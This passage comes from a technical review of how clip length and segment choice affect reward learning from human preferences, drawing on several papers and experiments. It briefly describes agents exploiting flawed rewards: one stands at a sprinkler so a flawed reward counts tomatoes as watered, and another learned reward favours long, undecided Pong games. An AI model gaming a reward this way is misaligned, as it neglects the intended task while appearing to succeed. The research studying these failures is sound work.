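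Cutting an episode into clips does not change the direction of the gradient, which depends only on the value of each action and the proportions in which states are visited. Each action has the same value in a clip as in the full task, because the score at the end of the clip includes all the return still to come. The clips also visit states in the same proportions as the policy does over a full discounted episode, provided the system samples their starting points accordingly. The result holds exactly only while the policy being trained is the one that made the recordings.

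Clip length therefore introduces no bias of its own. It matters because raters misjudge the future and because the footage is limited.

#### The best length in theory

Suppose that the pairs shown to the rater contain *N* steps in total, so there are *N*/(2*L*) pairs. Assmus and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated average clip score is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{(L/N)\,\ln(2/\delta)}}{1-\gamma}\;+\;\nu\,\gamma^{L-1}.$$

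As clips get longer, the first term grows because the same footage yields fewer clips to average over, and the second shrinks because the rater's guess about the future starts later and is discounted more.

The table compares a fixed 10,000 steps of footage with a fixed 500 pairs, assuming a discount factor of 0.9, δ = 0.05 and a value error of up to 5. Rewards in this analysis lie between 0 and 1, so returns lie between 0 and 10, and an error of 5 is half that range.

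| Clip length (steps) | Pairs from 10,000 steps | Error bound, 10,000 steps | Steps in 500 pairs | Error bound, 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5.2 | 1,000 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 500 | 2.5 | 10,000 | 2.5 |
| 35 | 143 | 1.3 | 35,000 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.9 | 100,000 | 0.6 |

When the total amount of footage is fixed, the bound is lowest at about 34 steps and then rises. When the number of pairs is fixed instead, the first term no longer depends on length, so longer clips always lower the bound. For the same rater and task, 100-step clips can therefore look better or worse than 35-step ones, depending on which quantity is fixed.

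For a fixed amount of footage, the best clip length is about 21 steps if the total is 1,000 steps, 34 if it is 10,000, 46 if it is 100,000 and 58 if it is a million. More footage makes the average more precise, so the rater's misjudgement of the future becomes the larger problem, and longer clips reduce it.

The best length also depends on how badly the rater misjudges the future. With 10,000 steps of footage and a value error of at most 0.5 instead of 5, the bound would be lowest for single-step clips. In this theory, longer clips help only because they leave less of the future for the rater to estimate.

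The bound is a worst-case limit on the error in an average score, not a measure of an agent's performance. It also assumes that each clip's score is known, although raters give only yes-or-no answers, so it does not account for the flattening of the logistic curve.

#### The cheetah test

Assmus and colleagues tested the bound's prediction on a simulated cheetah with 1,000-step episodes. They tried clips of 5 to 40 steps, in increments of 5, with six budgets ranging from about 5,600 to 180,000 steps of footage per policy update. The differences in results between clip lengths were small, so the researchers averaged 4,000 runs for each setting. The best clip length grew with the budget, as predicted.

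The simulated rater, however, had much more information than the one in the theory. The program estimated the future after a clip by adding up the discounted rewards that the agent actually went on to collect in that recording. Adding this to the rewards inside the clip gives the return from the clip's first step onward, wherever the clip ends. The score difference between two given starting points is therefore the same for 5-step clips as for 40-step clips.

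This rater was not at a disadvantage when it saw only a short clip. Its only error about the future came from chance variation in a single recorded run, much of which averages out over many clips, whereas a person's mistaken belief would not. Clip length still affected how many pairs could be cut from the footage and how many actions shared the credit for each answer. The test supports the claim that the best length grows with the budget, but not the claim that longer clips correct a person's misjudgement of the future.

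#### Clips against whole episodes

In their main robotics experiment, Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three methods that use preferences between whole trajectories. Online DPO and P3O adjust the policy directly from comparisons. ZPG makes small random changes to the policy and moves it towards the version the rater prefers. The researchers lengthened the episodes in stages and measured the average reward per step. They tested SP3O with clips of 5, 20 and 50 steps and averaged each result over 100 runs.

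| Task | Improves with longer episodes | Stays level | Gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | SP3O, Online DPO | P3O | ZPG |
| Cheetah | none | SP3O, P3O | Online DPO, ZPG |
| Swimmer | SP3O | none | Online DPO, P3O, ZPG |

With the longest episodes, at least one of the three clip lengths beat all the whole-trajectory methods on every task. Flattening is unlikely to explain this, because the simulated rater scaled down differences between long episodes so that a given difference in average reward led to the same probability of a win at every episode length.

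The number of answers probably matters more. At each update, Online DPO and P3O compared 45 pairs of episodes. SP3O used the same number of steps, so with 1,000-step episodes it compared 900 pairs of 50-step clips or 9,000 pairs of 5-step clips. Longer episodes gave SP3O more pairs, while the other methods still had 45 or fewer. The comparison shows that methods can learn more from a fixed amount of footage when it is cut into clips, if there is no limit on the number of answers.

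Another experiment trained a language model to produce less toxic text. SP3O compared single sentences, while the other methods compared whole passages, and an automated toxicity detector supplied the preferences. SP3O and P3O performed about equally on passages of up to 64 tokens. With passages of up to 128 and 256 tokens, SP3O reduced toxicity faster than P3O and Online DPO. Longer passages again gave SP3O more pairs to compare.

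### What simulated raters leave out

A program can add up 200 rewards as easily as one. Unlike a human rater, it doesn't need time to get oriented, forget the start of a clip or get tired. Researchers can add random mistakes, as Verma and Metcalf did, but theirs were no more likely on long clips than on short ones. These simulations therefore measure how much the agent learns from a label, but not how much time and effort a person would need to provide it.

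Giving each clip length the same number of labels, or the same amount of footage, does not give each the same amount of human time. Using the first set of numbers from the earlier model of a rater's hour, and assuming 50 steps last 1.5 seconds, a label takes about 2.5 seconds for a single step, 4 seconds for 50 steps and 8.5 seconds for 200.

In the LEMUR test, a person would need 20 minutes to give 300 labels on 50-step clips. In the same time, they could give 480 labels on single steps, whereas matching the amount of footage would require 15,000. For very short clips, an equal number of labels is therefore much closer to equal labeling time than equal footage is. For long clips, an equal number of labels gives them too much of an advantage, because each label takes longer. In Verma and Metcalf's test, 200-step clips performed no better than 50-step clips, even though they would take a person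 about twice as long to label.

Giving each clip length the same total footage favors short clips, because the same footage takes longer to judge when it is cut into shorter clips. SP3O's simulated rater judged each pair 50 times, whether the pair showed clips or whole episodes. For one policy update with 1,000-step episodes, a human would need about 20 hours to judge the 45 whole-episode pairs, about 50 hours for the 50-step clips and about 330 hours for the 5-step clips, even though all three show the same number of steps. Training took 100 such updates. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only settings where feedback is easy to obtain, and they suggest using rules or AI judges.

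Several of these papers also used human labels, but none varied clip length within a task. Knox and colleagues used only 3-step clips in their delivery experiment. For LEMUR, two of the researchers each labelled 200 pairs of 50-step clips in under 30 minutes, or less than 9 seconds per pair. Their labels produced visibly different gaits, one with long strides and the other low and crouched.

Yang and colleagues reused two sets of 100 human labels on 100-step clips of a simulated hand turning a pen. They found that 60% of the labels in one set and 55% in the other contradicted the task's reward formula, which a noiseless synthetic rater would always follow. The researchers treat the disagreement as noise, but the raters may have been judging something the formula leaves out. It is unclear whether clip length contributed, because there are no labels on shorter clips of the same movements.

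## When is something other than a fixed-length clip compared?

A fixed-length clip starts and stops wherever the program cuts it, so it can split an event or end just before the outcome. Researchers have tried comparing complete episodes, complete answers from language models and single moments in a long recording. They have also proposed clips whose boundaries follow the agent's behaviour. These alternatives give raters more context or cleaner start and end points, but they often take longer to view or make credit assignment harder.

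### Whole episodes

A rater who watches a whole episode sees what led up to each event and what followed it. But *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* used simulated raters, and it used whole episodes for a reason related to the simulation.

A program that produces synthetic labels needs a rule for choosing the better recording. Comparing partial returns is simple, but in the delivery experiment this rule predicted people's choices between short clips less well than segment regret did. Calculating regret requires state values, which would have taken an extremely large amount of computation for most of the tasks in the paper. Comparing whole episodes avoids this computation. In a deterministic task, partial return and regret favour the same episode if both episodes start in the same state and end in the same state, so the program can just add up rewards.

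This argument doesn't account for luck, because a bad decision can still lead to a high return. It also doesn't show how people judge long episodes. The delivery experiment used only 3-step clips, and the researchers acknowledge that people might not judge full episodes by regret.

The method starts with a hand-written reward function that is partly wrong and learns a correction from comparisons. The experiments covered four simulated tasks: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient, controlling self-driving cars as they join a highway, and watering tomatoes in a grid world. Episodes lasted from 100 to 5,760 steps. Each comparison paired an episode from the current agent with one from a reference policy, such as a policy that imitates governments' real lockdown decisions.

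By the end of training, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward function from scratch, on all four tasks. After two corrections, it was already well ahead on every task except the highway, where it tied with learning from scratch. These results are averages over three runs.

Comparing whole episodes makes credit assignment harder, and the researchers suspect that this caused some of the noise in their results. In the tomato task, for example, the flawed reward function treats every tomato as watered whenever the agent stands at a sprinkler, so the agent goes there and neglects the plants. If the rater prefers an episode in which the reference policy waters a few tomatoes, the program can fit this label either by lowering the reward for standing at the sprinkler or by raising the reward for everything the reference policy did, including its wasted moves.

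The method therefore penalises changes to the rewards in the preferred episode, which makes it more likely to lower the rewards in the rejected one. It also penalises corrections to pairs that the original reward function already ranks correctly. Without these penalties, the corrected function gave too much reward to the reference policy's poor actions, and the agents did worse.

### Short pieces of ranked episodes

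People can also rank whole episodes while the reward model trains on shorter pieces. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such method, T-REX, which starts with a small set of recorded episodes ranked from worst to best. T-REX picks two episodes, cuts a piece of equal length from each, and labels the piece from the higher-ranked episode as better. It then fits a reward model to these labels with the usual Bradley–Terry formula.

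T-REX used 50-step pieces of 1,000-step episodes for simulated robots, and pieces of 50 to 100 steps for most Atari games. For each of these games, it drew 6,000 pairs of pieces from 12 recordings, which would form only 66 pairs if compared whole. SURF also reuses a label on shorter crops, but its crops keep most of the original clip, whereas a T-REX piece may contain only 5% of the episode.

A piece gets the wrong label when it comes from a bad moment in a good episode or a good moment in a bad one. Suppose the better of two episodes leads by 0.1 per step on average, but the difference at each step varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The label would then be wrong for about 38% of 10-step pieces, 24% of 50-step pieces and 16% of 100-step pieces, but for less than 0.1% of complete 1,000-step episodes. These random errors partly average out over thousands of pairs, but the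 model may still learn to reward a harmful action that happens to be more common in the better episodes, because that pattern does not average out.

Another source of error in games is that a late moment in a poor game may show more progress than an early moment in a good one. Brown and colleagues therefore required the piece from the better game to start no earlier than the piece from the worse game. This rule improved the results, probably in part because it encouraged the model to give higher rewards as the game progressed.

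Such a model may also reward an agent just for lasting longer. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear win or loss. Brown and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the poor demonstrations, but the rule about starting times may have contributed.

T-REX still beat the best recording in seven of the eight games when it used rankings based on the true score. It scored no points in the eighth, Hero. In the driving game Enduro, the agent also scored no points with short pieces, so the researchers switched to whole games, keeping only every third to sixth frame. The agent then scored 587, compared with 84 for the best recording.

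Brown and colleagues also tested human rankings by showing Amazon Mechanical Turk workers pairs of game recordings and taking the most common answer from six labels per pair. Seeing more of a game didn't guarantee accurate labels. These majority answers agreed with the true scores 88% of the time in Breakout but only 59% in Enduro. The Enduro agent trained on them scored almost nothing, although T-REX beat the best recording in five of the eight games. Brown and colleagues regard these accuracies as a lower bound because some workers may have clicked at random.

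### Whole answers from language models

When people compare language models' answers, they usually read two complete replies to the same prompt. Knox and colleagues (2024) describe this as comparing clips of length 1, where the state is the conversation so far and the action is the entire reply, even if it contains hundreds of words.

Comparing whole replies removes several problems with robot clips. Both replies start from the same conversation, so neither has an easier start, and neither is cut off in the middle. The reward model gives each reply a single score and does not have to divide it among words. But the language model writes one token at a time. In a common training method, the last token gets the score for the whole reply and every other token gets a reward of 0. The reinforcement learning algorithm must then estimate which earlier tokens contributed to the score.

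Treating each reply as a separate one-step task also amounts to setting the discount factor to 0 during training, so later replies in the conversation count for nothing. Knox and colleagues call this choice unexplained, since rewards normally add up over a whole task. Knox and colleagues showed in 2022 that one-step clips do not reveal the discount factor, so the labels can't correct the choice.

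Suppose a user makes an ambiguous request. A guess gets a reward of 1 now and nothing later, while a clarifying question gets nothing now but leads to a reply with a reward of 3. A rater who considers only the immediate reward prefers the guess with probability 0.73. A rater who judges by regret prefers the question with probability 0.88, because the question has a regret of 0 and the guess has a regret of 2.

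If raters judge by regret, the scores learned from their choices are advantages. Choosing the reply with the highest score is then the right policy for the whole conversation, and the training code stays the same. Knox and colleagues argue that this explains more consistently why such training works. But raters must then foresee where a reply will lead, which is harder when more turns remain.

The same difficulty arises when a model edits files and runs tests over many turns. A label comparing entire runs does not show which edit mattered, but a rater who compares single turns may judge useful preparation worthless, as the AI judge did with opening the microwave in the household-chores experiment.

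### Marks within one long recording

Comparing two long recordings is especially hard when they show different tasks. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, faced this problem with agents in a simulated house. In each five-minute session, a person gave an agent instructions or asked it questions, so no two sessions were alike. Raters watched one recording and marked the moments when the agent made progress or a mistake, instead of comparing sessions. They could move backwards and forwards through the video to check what an action led to before marking it.

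The researchers turned these marks into comparisons between earlier and later moments of the same session. Their model gives a score *U* to everything that has happened up to a given time. If a rater marked progress between times *t*₁ and *t*₂, training raises the probability

$$P(t_2 \succ t_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U(t_2) - U(t_1))}}.$$

If the rater marked a mistake, training lowers the predicted reward. Suppose an agent has to put a toy duck on a shelf. It picks up the duck after 10 seconds and drops it after 20, and the rater marks both events.

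| Moments compared | Marks between them | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 15 seconds | Progress | Later moment should score higher |
| 15 and 25 seconds | Mistake | Earlier moment should score higher |
| 5 and 25 seconds | Both | Pair ignored |
| 25 and 30 seconds | None | Scores should be about equal |

The agent's reward at each step is the change in *U*. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final value of *U* minus its starting value. The agent therefore gains nothing by repeatedly picking up and dropping the duck, as long as each drop lowers *U* by as much as each pickup raised it.

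The unmarked stretches also help set the zero point of the reward. If the model wrongly added 0.1 to the reward at every step, *U* would rise by 5 over 50 uneventful steps. Training penalises the square of that change, so it pushes the reward for uneventful steps towards 0. Comparing equal-length clips cannot reveal this error.

Abramson and colleagues collected about 5.1 million marks on 365,000 sessions, or 14 per session. Watching five minutes of video at normal speed would take as long as answering 75 short-clip questions at 4 seconds each. But each mark identifies a particular moment, which makes credit assignment easier, and the rater knows the instruction and what happened before that moment.

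An agent trained with both imitation and these rewards succeeded in 89% of live interactions, which was 93% of the human success rate and significantly better than imitation alone. The researchers also trained a model to predict the marks directly and used its predictions as rewards. This worked better than imitation alone but significantly worse than turning the marks into comparisons.

The method depends on people recognising progress before the task is finished. The instructions counted wandering into the wrong room as a mistake, but an agent may need to visit another room to find a missing object. Abramson and colleagues warn that their agents could become short-sighted and avoid necessary actions because raters often mark them as setbacks. Training also gives every mark equal weight, so picking up the duck counts as much as putting it on the shelf.

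*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a related approach by Cui and Niekum, in which the rater, rather than a program, chooses where to divide a recording into good and bad parts.

### Clips that follow skills or events

Mu and colleagues use skills to choose which clips to compare. Before collecting any labels, their agent learns a range of distinct behaviours, each identified by a set of numbers. Another network predicts the return of each behaviour under the current reward model. The program then scores each candidate pair of clips as

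$$(1 + \text{difference in predicted return}) \times (1 + \text{disagreement between reward models}),$$

with both quantities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A pair with a difference of 0.9 and a disagreement of 0.3 scores 2.47, while one with a difference of 0.1 and a disagreement of 0.9 scores 2.09. The program chooses the first pair, although choosing by disagreement alone would favour the second.

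This makes pairs easier for raters to tell apart but doesn't solve the problem of missing context. Every clip still has 50 steps, and the program may cut it in the middle of an action. The method of Ni and colleagues, which selects fixed-length clips with visible movement, has the same limit.

Clips could instead begin and end when the events do. Zhang and colleagues suggest extending preferences to the outcomes of *options*, which are longer actions with their own stopping conditions. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, one option might be to reach the bottom of a ladder. A rater comparing two attempts would see whether each succeeded, but one attempt might take 20 steps and the other 35. A preference for the safer-looking attempt could then distort the reward's zero point, as with other clips of unequal length.

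A person or an algorithm must also decide where an event begins and ends. Liu and colleagues' algorithm can choose where to cut after an episode ends, but their analysis did not show that cutting at meaningful points helps.

### Letting the length vary

Zhang and colleagues proposed letting raters or the agent adjust the clip length, but did not test this. In the steady-edge example, the agent could use its current reward model to predict the edge and choose the most informative length, which is about 240 steps for an edge of 0.01. A label on clips of that length carries about 29 times as much information as a label on 25-step clips. With the invented timings used earlier, and 50 steps lasting 1.5 seconds, the rater would take only three times as long to give it.

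The agent would have to estimate how much better one clip is than the other before asking for a comparison, so an agent with a poor reward model would choose poor lengths. Raters don't need such an estimate, because they can keep watching until they see a difference. But a rater who stops as soon as one cheetah pulls ahead may miss it falling over a second later.
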